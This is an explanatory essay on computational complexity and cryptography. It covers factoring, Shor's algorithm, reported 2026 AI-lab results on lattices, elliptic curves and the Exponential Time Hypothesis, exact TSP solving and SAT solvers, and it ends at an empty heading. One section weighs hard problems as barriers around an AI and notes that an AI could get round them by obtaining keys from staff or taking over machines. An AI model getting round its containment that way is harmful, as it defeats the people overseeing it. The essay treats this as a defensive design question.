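RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, depends on the gap between the third column and the last. To make a 2,048-bit key, a computer tests random numbers of about 308 digits until it finds two primes. Roughly one in 700 numbers of that size is prime. The computer publishes the product of the two primes and keeps the primes secret.

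The public record for numbers of this kind is RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored it in September 2026, according to *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped him adapt open-source number field sieve software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. Weis stressed that the algorithm had not become significantly faster. By the formula above, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work, which a large data centre could manage. A 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much, or roughly a trillion GPU-years.

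Google Research published six AI-generated papers on factoring in November 2026. In BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, says the papers prove the sieve's running time without the unproved assumptions behind the usual estimate. If the proofs are right, they establish how fast the existing method runs but do not make it faster.

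### Short proofs for both answers

Factoring may turn out to be in P. A polynomial-time method would greatly surprise cryptographers, but it probably wouldn't imply that P = NP, because few theorists believe that factoring is NP-complete.

The reason is that both answers have short proofs. As a yes-or-no problem, factoring asks whether N has a divisor between 2 and k. Such a divisor proves a yes, and the complete list of prime factors proves a no, since anyone can check that they are prime and multiply to N. For example, 7 · 13 shows that 91 has no divisor between 2 and 6. If an NP-complete problem had short proofs for both answers, every problem in NP would have them too. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT input would then have a short proof that no assignment works, which most theorists doubt. Primality also has short proofs for both answers. A factor proves that a number is composite, and Vaughan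 Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof of primality, 27 years before anyone had a polynomial-time test.

Linear programming, finding the best values under a list of linear constraints, has the same history. Mathematicians knew short proofs for both yes and no answers well before Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method in 1979. Short proofs for both answers usually come from a theorem about the structure of the problem, and an algorithm can sometimes use the same structure. This is at best a tendency, since factoring has had such proofs for half a century and no one has found a fast method for it on ordinary computers. Still, problems of this kind look like better targets for a superintelligence than NP-complete ones, because solving them quickly would overturn much less of what theorists believe.

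### What a quantum computer adds

Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring in 1994. No one has built a quantum computer large enough to run it on real encryption keys, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes.

Shor's algorithm uses the fact that the remainders of successive powers repeat. The powers of 3, for example, leave remainders 3, 9, 27, 81, 61 and 1 when divided by 91, and then the same six again. The period is therefore 6, and raising 3 to half the period gives 3³ = 27, the number used above to find the factors 7 and 13. The same step works for at least half of the possible starting values whenever N is odd and has at least two different prime factors. But for a 300-digit N, the period itself may have nearly 300 digits, so an ordinary computer can't find it by listing powers until they repeat.

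A quantum computer can hold a very large number of exponents in one combined state and compute all the powers in a single pass, but a measurement returns only one of them at random. Shor's algorithm therefore makes the possibilities interfere, like overlapping waves, before the measurement. Almost everything cancels except frequencies that fit the period, so the measurement is likely to give a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period. With simple arithmetic, this takes on the order of n³ steps, not counting the large overhead of correcting hardware errors.

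3-SAT has no known repeating pattern of this kind. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in the 1990s that a quantum computer needs on the order of 2^(n/2) tests if it can use the conditions only to test assignments. Grover's algorithm achieves this bound. An efficient quantum method for NP-complete problems would therefore have to exploit some structure in the conditions. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

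### The announcements of December 2026

Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most secure web connections. Someone adds a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result, and an attacker has to recover the secret number. Post-quantum cryptography replaces both RSA and elliptic curves with problems that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. Its main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In late November and early December 2026, rumours and announcements about factoring, elliptic curves and lattices appeared within about ten days, and many people confused them.

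The factoring claim was only a rumour. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces it to a comment Aaronson posted on his blog on 24 November and later struck out. He had heard that OpenAI or Anthropic might have a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but didn't know how much to believe it. Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard from a few people that a lab had broken 2,048-bit RSA. No lab had publicly claimed this by 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

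The result Anthropic published on 30 November is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. With the number of components fixed, its running time is quasi-polynomial, like that of the n^(log₂ n) method mentioned earlier. Members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, received the results two weeks in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest standard versions. The algorithm has an advantage as each component of the lattice grows, but the standards keep each component at size 256 and add more components for extra security, so the better growth rate doesn't help an attacker there.

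CIRG expects others to improve the attack and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems. Anthropic said in a published statement, reported in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, but CIRG mentions separate, slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's claimed refutation of the ETH.

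The government warnings of 2 December concerned something else. In a joint statement, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the problem or the method. They call the companies' models "super intelligence", a much looser use of the term than in complexity debates. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, partly because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

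Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster transition the same day. On 3 December the standards agency NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

The best guess is that the undisclosed discovery weakens 256-bit elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers this from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for, which covers the common 256-bit curves but not RSA or the larger curves P-384 and P-521. He also argues that the method must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would threaten nobody yet without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mentioned none. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries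 threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report citing an unnamed person, who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sharply shortened the time needed to break two 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, and that RSA was unaffected. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Tsai (2026) quotes him in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, along with a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

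If the guess is right, the discovery would be remarkable, because the best published attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps and, unlike the number field sieve, runs in fully exponential time. A better method might still be exponential with a smaller constant, or might exploit a property of particular curves. As of 3 December, no one had published a running time or a method for outsiders to check. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is compatible with Valsorda's reading, because a serious weakness can exist before anyone demonstrates a practical break.

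### Hard problems as barriers around an AI

In April 2026, before any of this had happened, Adams proposed using hard problems as barriers. Such barriers are appealing because they wouldn't depend on how the AI thinks. He wrote that serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete, because complexity theory is such a strong mathematical structure. Complexity theory gives cryptography less support than he suggests.

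Adams's examples of hard problems are NP-complete, which describes their difficulty only in the worst case. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. The defender has to generate a random input, usually together with a secret that makes it easy to solve, and almost every such input must be hard for everyone else. One of Adams's examples, the knapsack problem, is to find the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built an encryption system on a closely related NP-complete problem. To let the owner decrypt messages, they had to start from easy inputs and disguise them. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack on the disguised inputs, which did not make the general problem any easier.

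Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't close this gap, because no one knows how to derive secure encryption from it. Cryptographers use problems like factoring, which probably aren't NP-complete. Lattice problems have a better link between the two kinds of hardness. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that solving random inputs of one lattice problem would yield approximate solutions for every lattice. But these approximations are looser than any that theorists have shown to be NP-hard, so the guarantee still depends on a conjecture.

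The main evidence for these conjectures is that skilled people have tried for decades to refute them and failed. This is good evidence about what people can do, but weaker evidence about a system that is better at mathematics than they are, which is the kind of system the barrier is meant to constrain. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, in July 2026. No system in production was affected. Attackers often exploit the useful mathematical structure in a cryptosystem. Anthropic's quantum algorithm works on the extra algebraic structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient, and CIRG counts the company's failure to find a similar attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence for their security.

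Adams also writes that P = NP would break all practical cryptography. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, more carefully points out that the damage would depend on how efficient the new algorithms were. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would be too slow to threaten anyone. The barrier proposal needs the same caution, because hardness results describe how the work grows with the size of the problem and don't establish how hard it is to break a lock of one fixed size.

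An AI also doesn't need to solve the hard problem behind an encryption scheme if it can obtain the key from a careless employee or take over the computer where the data is stored unencrypted. Paoletto cites IBM for the claim that human error causes most data breaches. Valsorda urges people to replace their elliptic curves, but adds that flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine might still matter more than the cryptography.

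Adams's proposal is most convincing for narrow jobs, such as keeping a file unreadable or making sure that a machine accepts only signed commands. CIRG's advice to users of the new standards applies directly to these jobs. A designer can combine schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that the AI has to break all of them, and can make a broken scheme quick to replace.

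## Route planning and logic problems that solvers handle in practice

Companies that plan delivery routes or check chip designs face NP-hard problems, yet software often solves very large cases exactly. The inputs to these problems come from the companies' ordinary work, whereas cryptographers deliberately look for hard inputs.

### Finding a shortest tour and proving it

In March 2025, William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues finished solving a travelling salesman problem with 81,998 stops, all of them bars in South Korea. They computed a tour and proved that no tour is shorter. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Exhaustive search is impractical even for 22 cities, which allow 21!/2, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹, round trips. *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000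 years for 22 cities, which is about right for exhaustive search. But a dynamic program from 1962, which stores the best route through each subset of the cities, needs only about n² · 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 22 cities that is two billion steps, which take a few seconds.

Finding the optimal tour took much less time than proving it was optimal. Keld Helsgaun used his heuristic LKH, which improves a tour by repeatedly exchanging a few links for others, to find a good tour within an hour of receiving the data. A day later, he merged 47 such tours into one that turned out to be optimal. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes the months of work that went into the proof.

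The proof relies on linear programming. The solver gives every link between two cities a value from 0 to 1. In a real tour, each link has the value 1 (used) or 0 (unused), and the values at each city add up to 2 because the tour arrives once and leaves once. The linear program keeps the rule about sums but allows fractions, and it minimizes the total length of the links, with each length multiplied by the link's value. Every tour is still a permitted solution, so this minimum can't be greater than the length of the shortest tour. A computer can find this lower bound quickly.

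Suppose six cities form two groups of three. Travel within a group costs 2, each city has one partner in the other group at a cost of 1, and all other links cost 3. The cheapest fractional solution gives the three partner links the value 1 and the six links within the groups the value ½, for a total cost of 9. No tour can use half a link, so the solver adds a cutting plane, a constraint that every tour satisfies but the current solution violates. In this case, the values of the links inside the first group and the three partner links can add up to at most 4 in any tour, but they add up to 4½ in the fractional solution. The limit holds because a tour that crosses between the groups twice uses two links inside the first group and at most two partner links, one that crosses four times uses one and at most three, and one that crosses six times uses none and at most three. With the new constraint,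 the minimum cost rises to 10. A tour that goes through one group, crosses to a partner and comes back through the other group costs 10, so it is optimal.

On large inputs, cutting planes alone rarely close the gap. The solver then turns to branch-and-bound. It picks a link and splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't, computes a new lower bound for each set, and drops any set whose bound shows that it can't contain a tour better than the best one known. Waterloo's figures show how much the size of this search can vary:

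| Input | Year solved | Subproblems | Total processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

For the Korean bars, the team spent longer on cutting planes and compared 16 ways of splitting the problem before each branch. They say they can't tell how much of the improvement was luck, because they can't run enough trials.

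Researchers had already solved a slightly larger input, 85,900 points from a chip application at Bell Laboratories, in 2006. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* still listed it as the largest solved instance in 2022. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that the solution took more than 136 years of processor time. A linear program with 18,312 added constraints gave a lower bound only 963 units below the tour's length of 142,382,641, and branching closed the remaining gap. The researchers also published a proof that a separate program can check in about 569 hours. The proof fits into 32 megabytes, although the definition of NP does not guarantee a short proof that no better tour exists.

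No one has proved which tour of the 1,904,711 cities in the world tour problem is shortest. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists a best tour of 7,515,755,912 metres, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025 and which is 44 metres shorter than the previous record. The lower bound, unchanged since 2007, is 7,512,218,268 metres, so Nagata's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest one.

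The size of a problem is a poor guide to its difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists a chip instance from 2002 as still open, although it has only 16,928 points and its best known tour and lower bound differ by 12 units in 52,850.

### How a SAT solver learns from a contradiction

Engineers translate many other problems into SAT, which is 3-SAT without the limit of three variables per condition. To check a chip design, for example, they write conditions that can all be satisfied only if the design can produce a particular error within a certain number of steps. If no assignment satisfies them all, the error can't happen within that many steps. Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, report that SAT solvers routinely handle practical inputs with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, often in close to linear time. Mathematicians also use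 these solvers to prove theorems.

The best solvers use conflict-driven clause learning ("clause" is the technical name for a condition). Take these four conditions, which might be part of a much larger input:

1. not A, or not D, or E
2. not A, or not D, or F
3. not E, or not F
4. not B, or C

The solver guesses that A is true, which forces nothing yet. It guesses that B is true, and condition 4 forces C to be true. It then guesses that D is true. Condition 1 now forces E and condition 2 forces F, which breaks condition 3.

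A simple backtracking program would undo the last guess and carry on, but a clause-learning solver first finds the cause of the contradiction. Condition 3 failed because E and F were both true, and each was true because A and D were. B and C did not contribute. The solver records a new condition, "not A, or not D", and jumps back to the point just after it guessed A, discarding the guess about B as well. The new condition immediately makes D false.

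If the solver had made twenty irrelevant guesses between A and D, simple backtracking might run into the same contradiction for each of their million combinations. The recorded condition prevents these repeats. Solvers also restart often while keeping what they have learned, and delete recorded conditions that seem unlikely to help again. Researchers compared twenty-year-old solvers on new computers with new solvers on twenty-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had improved performance more than better hardware had.

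### Where a direct method wins

Some inputs defeat this kind of search even though a direct method solves them easily. Consider equations over 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0, so that x + y = 1 means that exactly one of x and y is true:

- x + y = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + y + z = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels x and y and leaves z = 1. The second equation then gives y = 0, and the first gives x = 1. If the third equation is x + z = 1 instead, adding all three gives 0 = 1, so there is no solution. Gaussian elimination cancels variables systematically in this way. It takes about n³ steps for n equations in n variables, or about a billion steps when n is 1,000.

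A SAT solver can take the same equations written as ordinary conditions. The first equation, for example, becomes "x or y" and "not x, or not y". But the solver's reasoning then amounts to resolution, a rule that combines two conditions by cancelling a variable that is plain in one and negated in the other. In the example above, combining conditions 1 and 3 cancels E, and combining the result with condition 2 cancels F, which leaves the learned condition. If an input has no solution, a run of a basic clause-learning solver yields a resolution proof that none exists. So if every such proof is long, every run is long, however well the solver guesses.

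The contradictory system with three equations is the smallest member of a family that Grigori Tseitin studied in the 1960s. Each variable is a link in a network, and each point has an equation that requires its links to add up to 1. Every link appears in two equations and the number of points is odd, so adding all the equations gives 0 = 1. In 1987 Alasdair Urquhart proved that for certain well-connected networks every resolution proof of this contradiction is exponentially long. Resolution cannot add two equations in one step. It works only with "or" conditions, and an equation in k variables needs 2^(k−1) of them.

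The pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes, causes the same trouble. A person sees this by counting. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, cites Armin Haken's 1985 proof that resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove the principle. With 20 holes, the input has just 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Linear inequalities of the kind used for tours can express the counting directly, because the pigeons need at least n + 1 places and the holes have at most n.

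Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that resolution itself has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle if the solver may define new variables as abbreviations. Choosing useful abbreviations is another search, like the search for Rubik's Cube macros. Buss and Nordström note that some solvers now include Gaussian elimination. In both examples, the exponential running time comes from the method of reasoning, not the problem itself, so a system that recognised the hidden equations or the counting argument would have an enormous advantage over one that didn't.

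Thomas Schaefer showed in 1978 how far such shortcuts can go. Suppose a problem allows only certain types of condition on true-or-false variables, in any number and combination. Schaefer proved that it is in P if all its types fit at least one of these descriptions:

1. Making every variable true satisfies them.
2. Making every variable false satisfies them.
3. They are equivalent to "or" conditions on at most two variables each.
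4. They are equivalent to "or" conditions with at most one variable that is not negated.
5. They are equivalent to "or" conditions with at most one negated variable.
6. They are equivalent to equations over 0 and 1.

Every other choice of types gives an NP-complete problem. A small change in a condition can make an easy problem NP-complete. "An odd number of x, y and z are true" and "exactly one of x, y and z is true" differ only when all three variables are true, but the first is an equation and therefore easy, while the second is NP-complete.

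Unless P = NP, even a superintelligence couldn't add a seventh description to the list. It could still exploit how the conditions in a particular input are connected, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Why practical inputs are often easy

Malik and Zhang (2009) point out that nobody designs practical inputs to defeat a solver. Researchers have spent years trying to explain more precisely why these inputs are easy. Dynamic programming solves SAT quickly when the variables form a network close enough to a tree, but *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) notes that industrial inputs are often far from tree-like. Another proposed explanation is that these inputs have a small backdoor, a set of variables that makes the rest of the problem easy once the solver has set them. However, industrial inputs often have large backdoors, and backdoor size is only weakly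 related to running time.

Community structure looked like a more promising explanation. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that the variables in industrial inputs form clusters with many links inside and few between them, while those in random inputs do not. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) argues that this probably isn't enough to explain the solvers' success. For example, a hundred unconnected copies of a hard input have almost perfect community structure but are no easier to solve than one copy. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) looks at clusters within clusters, which track running time more closely, but the guarantees theorists have derived from them rest on unrealistic assumptions.

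*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) concludes that no existing measure both fits real inputs and gives rigorous guarantees. The common assumption, not yet backed by a theory, is that practical inputs have short proofs and that solvers somehow find them. This seems plausible for chips, because engineers usually have reasons to believe a design works, and a proof can follow those reasons.

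Random 3-SAT inputs are easier to analyse. If there are n variables and m conditions, each on three different variables, a given assignment satisfies all the conditions with probability (7/8)^m, so the average number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ · (7/8)^m. This falls below 1 when m exceeds about 5.2n, and beyond that point almost no input has a solution. According to calculations by physicists, solutions actually disappear earlier, at about 4.27 conditions per variable. Well below this ratio, solutions are plentiful and solvers find one quickly. Running times peak near the ratio and decrease again well above it, where contradictions turn up sooner. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe this easy-hard-easy pattern. Inputs well above the ratio are only relatively easy, because Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution proofs for them are still exponentially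 long at any fixed ratio.

Even near the peak, survey propagation, a heuristic that physicists introduced in 2002, can do much better. It found solutions to random inputs with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2, but it can't show that an input has no solution.

### Fortnow's Optiland

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, thinks progress of this kind is bringing many of the benefits people expected from P = NP. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021), he describes it as leading to "Optiland", a world where computers solve many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice and cryptography remains secure. In 2009 he had predicted that P = NP would make learning easy, because a computer could find the smallest program consistent with any data, and that image recognition and translation would then be nearly perfect. Machine learning has since delivered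 much of this without an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems. Fortnow thinks cryptography survives because its designers can choose hard problems, while most other NP problems come from nature or applications and are rarely the worst cases.

Fortnow makes a more limited point in *AI and Intro Theory*, an October 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity. Students used to take a proof that a problem was NP-complete as a reason to give up on it. A famous cartoon in a 1979 textbook shows an employee telling his boss that he can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can a long line of famous people. Fortnow now treats an NP-completeness proof as a starting point for trying other approaches.

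The advice is sound, and the solvers' performance supports it. The part of Optiland about cryptography looks less certain than it did in 2021, given what American agencies said in December 2026 about discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Optiland also comes with no guarantee, since Buss and Nordström say that people can construct inputs with just a few hundred variables that are far beyond every existing solver. OpenAI's claimed refutation of the ETH concerns worst-case running times for 3-SAT, which are a separate matter from speed on practical inputs.

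Approximate answers are often easier to find than exact ones, but how close a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to get depends on the problem. For tours between points in a plane, it can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest length. When the only condition on distances is that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the best known guarantee is a tour at most just under 1.5 times the shortest length. Guaranteeing less than 123/122 times the shortest length, or about 0.8% above it, is NP-hard.

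If the costs can be arbitrary, even finding a tour within a factor of 1,000 of the cheapest is NP-hard. The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network of n points has a round tour that visits each point once using only existing links. It assigns a cost of 1 to every existing link and 1,000n to every missing link. If such a tour exists, the cheapest one costs n, and if not, every tour costs more than 1,000n. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 would therefore reveal whether the tour exists. Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people is almost as hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a group within a factor of n^0.99 of the largest, and naming any one person achieves a factor of n.

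These theorems rule out guarantees made in advance for every input. The lower bound for the world tour covers only one input and took a long computation, but it shows that the tour is within 0.0471% of the optimum. Guaranteeing a tour within even 0.8% is NP-hard in general.

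## The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also concerns guarantees for every input. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced algorithms that would refute it. In early December the press still described both results as claims, but several complexity theorists already treat the hypothesis as false. If they are right, hundreds of papers relied on a false conjecture. But the new algorithms are useless on any input that could physically exist.

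### ETH and its stronger form

In k-SAT, each condition involves at most k variables. Gaspers (2019), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, defines δₖ as the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the constants c for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring polynomial factors. ETH is the hypothesis that δ₃ is greater than 0. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that δₖ approaches 1 as k grows, which would mean that for large k no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

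ETH could fail even if no single subexponential algorithm existed, because there might be a different algorithm for each c. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) calls the weaker claim that no single subexponential algorithm exists "uniform ETH". The new algorithms would refute both versions, since for every c, a subexponential algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough.

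Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999 because P ≠ NP is too coarse to explain how much NP-complete problems differ. Either all of these problems can be solved in polynomial time or none can, but Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013), in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability*, point out that their exact complexities vary widely. For example, one NP-complete problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. If the network can be drawn without crossing links, an algorithm needs only about 2^(c√n) steps for n points, while the known methods for general networks take exponential time.

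ETH explains the square root in 2^√n. Translating a 3-SAT input of size s into a network gives about s points, but the links may cross s² times, and removing each crossing adds a few points. The crossing-free network therefore has n ≈ s² points. Since √n ≈ s, an algorithm much faster than 2^√n for such networks would solve 3-SAT in much less than 2^s steps, which would contradict ETH.

This argument has a gap, because s counts conditions as well as variables, and a 3-SAT input can have on the order of n³ conditions. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane closed the gap with the sparsification lemma, which gives a procedure for splitting any 3-SAT input into at most 2^(ηn) inputs, for any η above 0, however small. Each of these inputs has a number of conditions proportional to n. To make a split, the procedure looks for a part, such as "x or y", that many conditions share. If that part is true,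 one short condition replaces them all, and if it is false, they all get shorter.

### The best algorithms before October 2026

Kovacs-Deak (2021) lists a deterministic 3-SAT algorithm by Makino and colleagues that takes 1.3303ⁿ steps and a randomised one by Hertli that takes 1.308ⁿ. Later work lowered Hertli's base to about 1.307. A 1.308ⁿ method could handle about 1,000 variables with the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated for the observable universe, compared with 400 for exhaustive search.

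An older algorithm by Paturi and others shows where such savings come from. It goes through the variables in random order and sets each one by a coin toss, unless a condition whose other variables are already set forces its value. If exactly one assignment satisfies the input, changing any single variable in it must break some condition. With probability at least 1/k, that variable comes last among the variables in the condition, which then forces the correct value. On average, at least n/k variables need no coin toss, so about 2^(n − n/k) runs are enough.

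This is 1.59ⁿ for k = 3 but 2^(0.99n) for k = 100, which is barely better than exhaustive search. The later algorithms also lose their advantage as k grows, which was one reason to believe SETH.

### The two announcements

OpenAI announced its result on 26 October 2026. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that, according to the company, an internal model found the proof on 16 October and the proof assistant Lean verified it the next day. The algorithm uses no randomness and counts the satisfying assignments exactly, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. It needs only polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

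Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time. For every fixed k, it is a polynomial in the size of the input times

2 to the power O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

where the O hides a constant factor. Because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, which makes the method subexponential. The proof that Lean checked has a slightly weaker bound, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it is still strong enough to refute ETH.

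Anthropic published its own paper hours later, also with Lean files, and listed "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) relays the company's statement that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI gives the same date for its discovery, and both dates come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's algorithm also counts solutions, and its bound has the same form as OpenAI's.

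### Replacing the search with algebra

The number of satisfying assignments is a sum with one term for each assignment. Each term is a product of factors, one per condition, and a factor is 1 if the assignment satisfies its condition and 0 if it doesn't. Exhaustive search computes the sum term by term. Pruned search skips blocks of terms that must be 0. A third option is to rearrange the sum.

Take the conditions "x or z", "not x, or y" and "not y, or not z". For each choice of y and z, count the values of x that satisfy the first two:

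| | y false | y true |
|---|---|---|
| z false | 0 | 1 |
| z true | 1 | 2 |

The third condition excludes only the case where y and z are both true. Adding the other three entries gives 2 satisfying assignments.

Making this table is a small matrix multiplication. Now let x, y and z each stand for a string of λ bits, and let each condition stand for a group of conditions. Each group becomes a table with N rows and N columns, where N = 2^λ. Combining two tables in the obvious way takes N³ steps, one for each assignment of x, y and z. Fast matrix multiplication takes fewer steps because it computes sums and differences chosen so that the unwanted terms cancel.

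Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's method extends this idea from three tables to K tables, with a string of bits shared by every pair:

1. Each table gets its own copy of the bits it shares with another table. An equality test, worth 1 if the two copies agree and 0 if they don't, keeps the copies consistent.
2. The algorithm takes the equality tests for a set of pairs and rewrites their product as an exact sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs.
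3. Each term has its own cheap order for combining tables. The algorithm merges groups of tables term by term.
4. The merged tables form a problem of the same kind, so the algorithm applies the procedure again.

The equality test for single bits a and b can be written as ½ + ½ · (−1)^a · (−1)^b, which equals 1 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. Each term splits into a part for a and a part for b. Doing this separately for every bit of a λ-bit string would save nothing, because it would produce 2^λ terms, as many as the string has possible values. Anthropic's algorithm does better by treating the tests on several pairs together.

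Each level of the recursion squares the number of tables, K, and multiplies the exponent of the running time by 1/√2. Two levels therefore halve the exponent but raise the number of tables to the fourth power, so the exponent shrinks like 1/√(log K). Since K can't usefully outgrow the input, this produces the √(log n) in the bound. The extra factor of log log n comes from sparsification.

Anthropic's method replaces the search with algebra. Theorists would not call it a combinatorial algorithm, an informal term for methods that avoid this kind of cancellation. At least one of the two algorithms in OpenAI's paper falls outside the class of methods for which Majdoddin proves limits.

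The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted their own proofs, favoring simplicity over the best bound. A post on Computational Complexity recommends starting with O'Donnell's and mentions Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the saving extends well beyond 3-SAT. If a standard theoretical computer can check a problem's yes answers in T steps, a machine can find the answers in time slightly subexponential in T.

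### When the new method would win

By a first estimate from the bound alone, the new method overtakes the 1.308ⁿ algorithm when n reaches about 2⁵⁵³, assuming a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms. With a constant of 10, n has to reach about 2^208,000.

Majdoddin computes the crossover from the actual constants, using the leading term of each bound and comparing it with the best earlier algorithms:

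| Algorithm | Inputs | Approximate crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as published | One condition per variable | 2^33,858 conditions |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's improvements | One condition per variable | 2⁴²⁰ conditions |
| Anthropic, as published | All 3-SAT inputs | 2^(2.2 trillion) variables |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's improvements | All 3-SAT inputs | 2^(8.6 billion) variables |
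| OpenAI, main algorithm | All 3-SAT inputs | At least 2^(10.9 billion) variables |

The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down even the smallest of these inputs. OpenAI's main algorithm is exhaustive search on inputs smaller than the size in the last row, according to a calculation by Stefan Szeider of TU Wien that Majdoddin cites. Majdoddin wrote the preprint with Anthropic's models, which is a reason for some caution, but another researcher independently obtained the figure of 2^33,858.

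Better bookkeeping won't make the method practical. Majdoddin argues that, under a simplified cost model, no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion can win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. A usable algorithm would need a different idea. Until someone has one, the limit of about 1,000 variables for a universe-sized computer stays where it was. (Practical solvers go far beyond that on many inputs, but without a guarantee.)

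### The review

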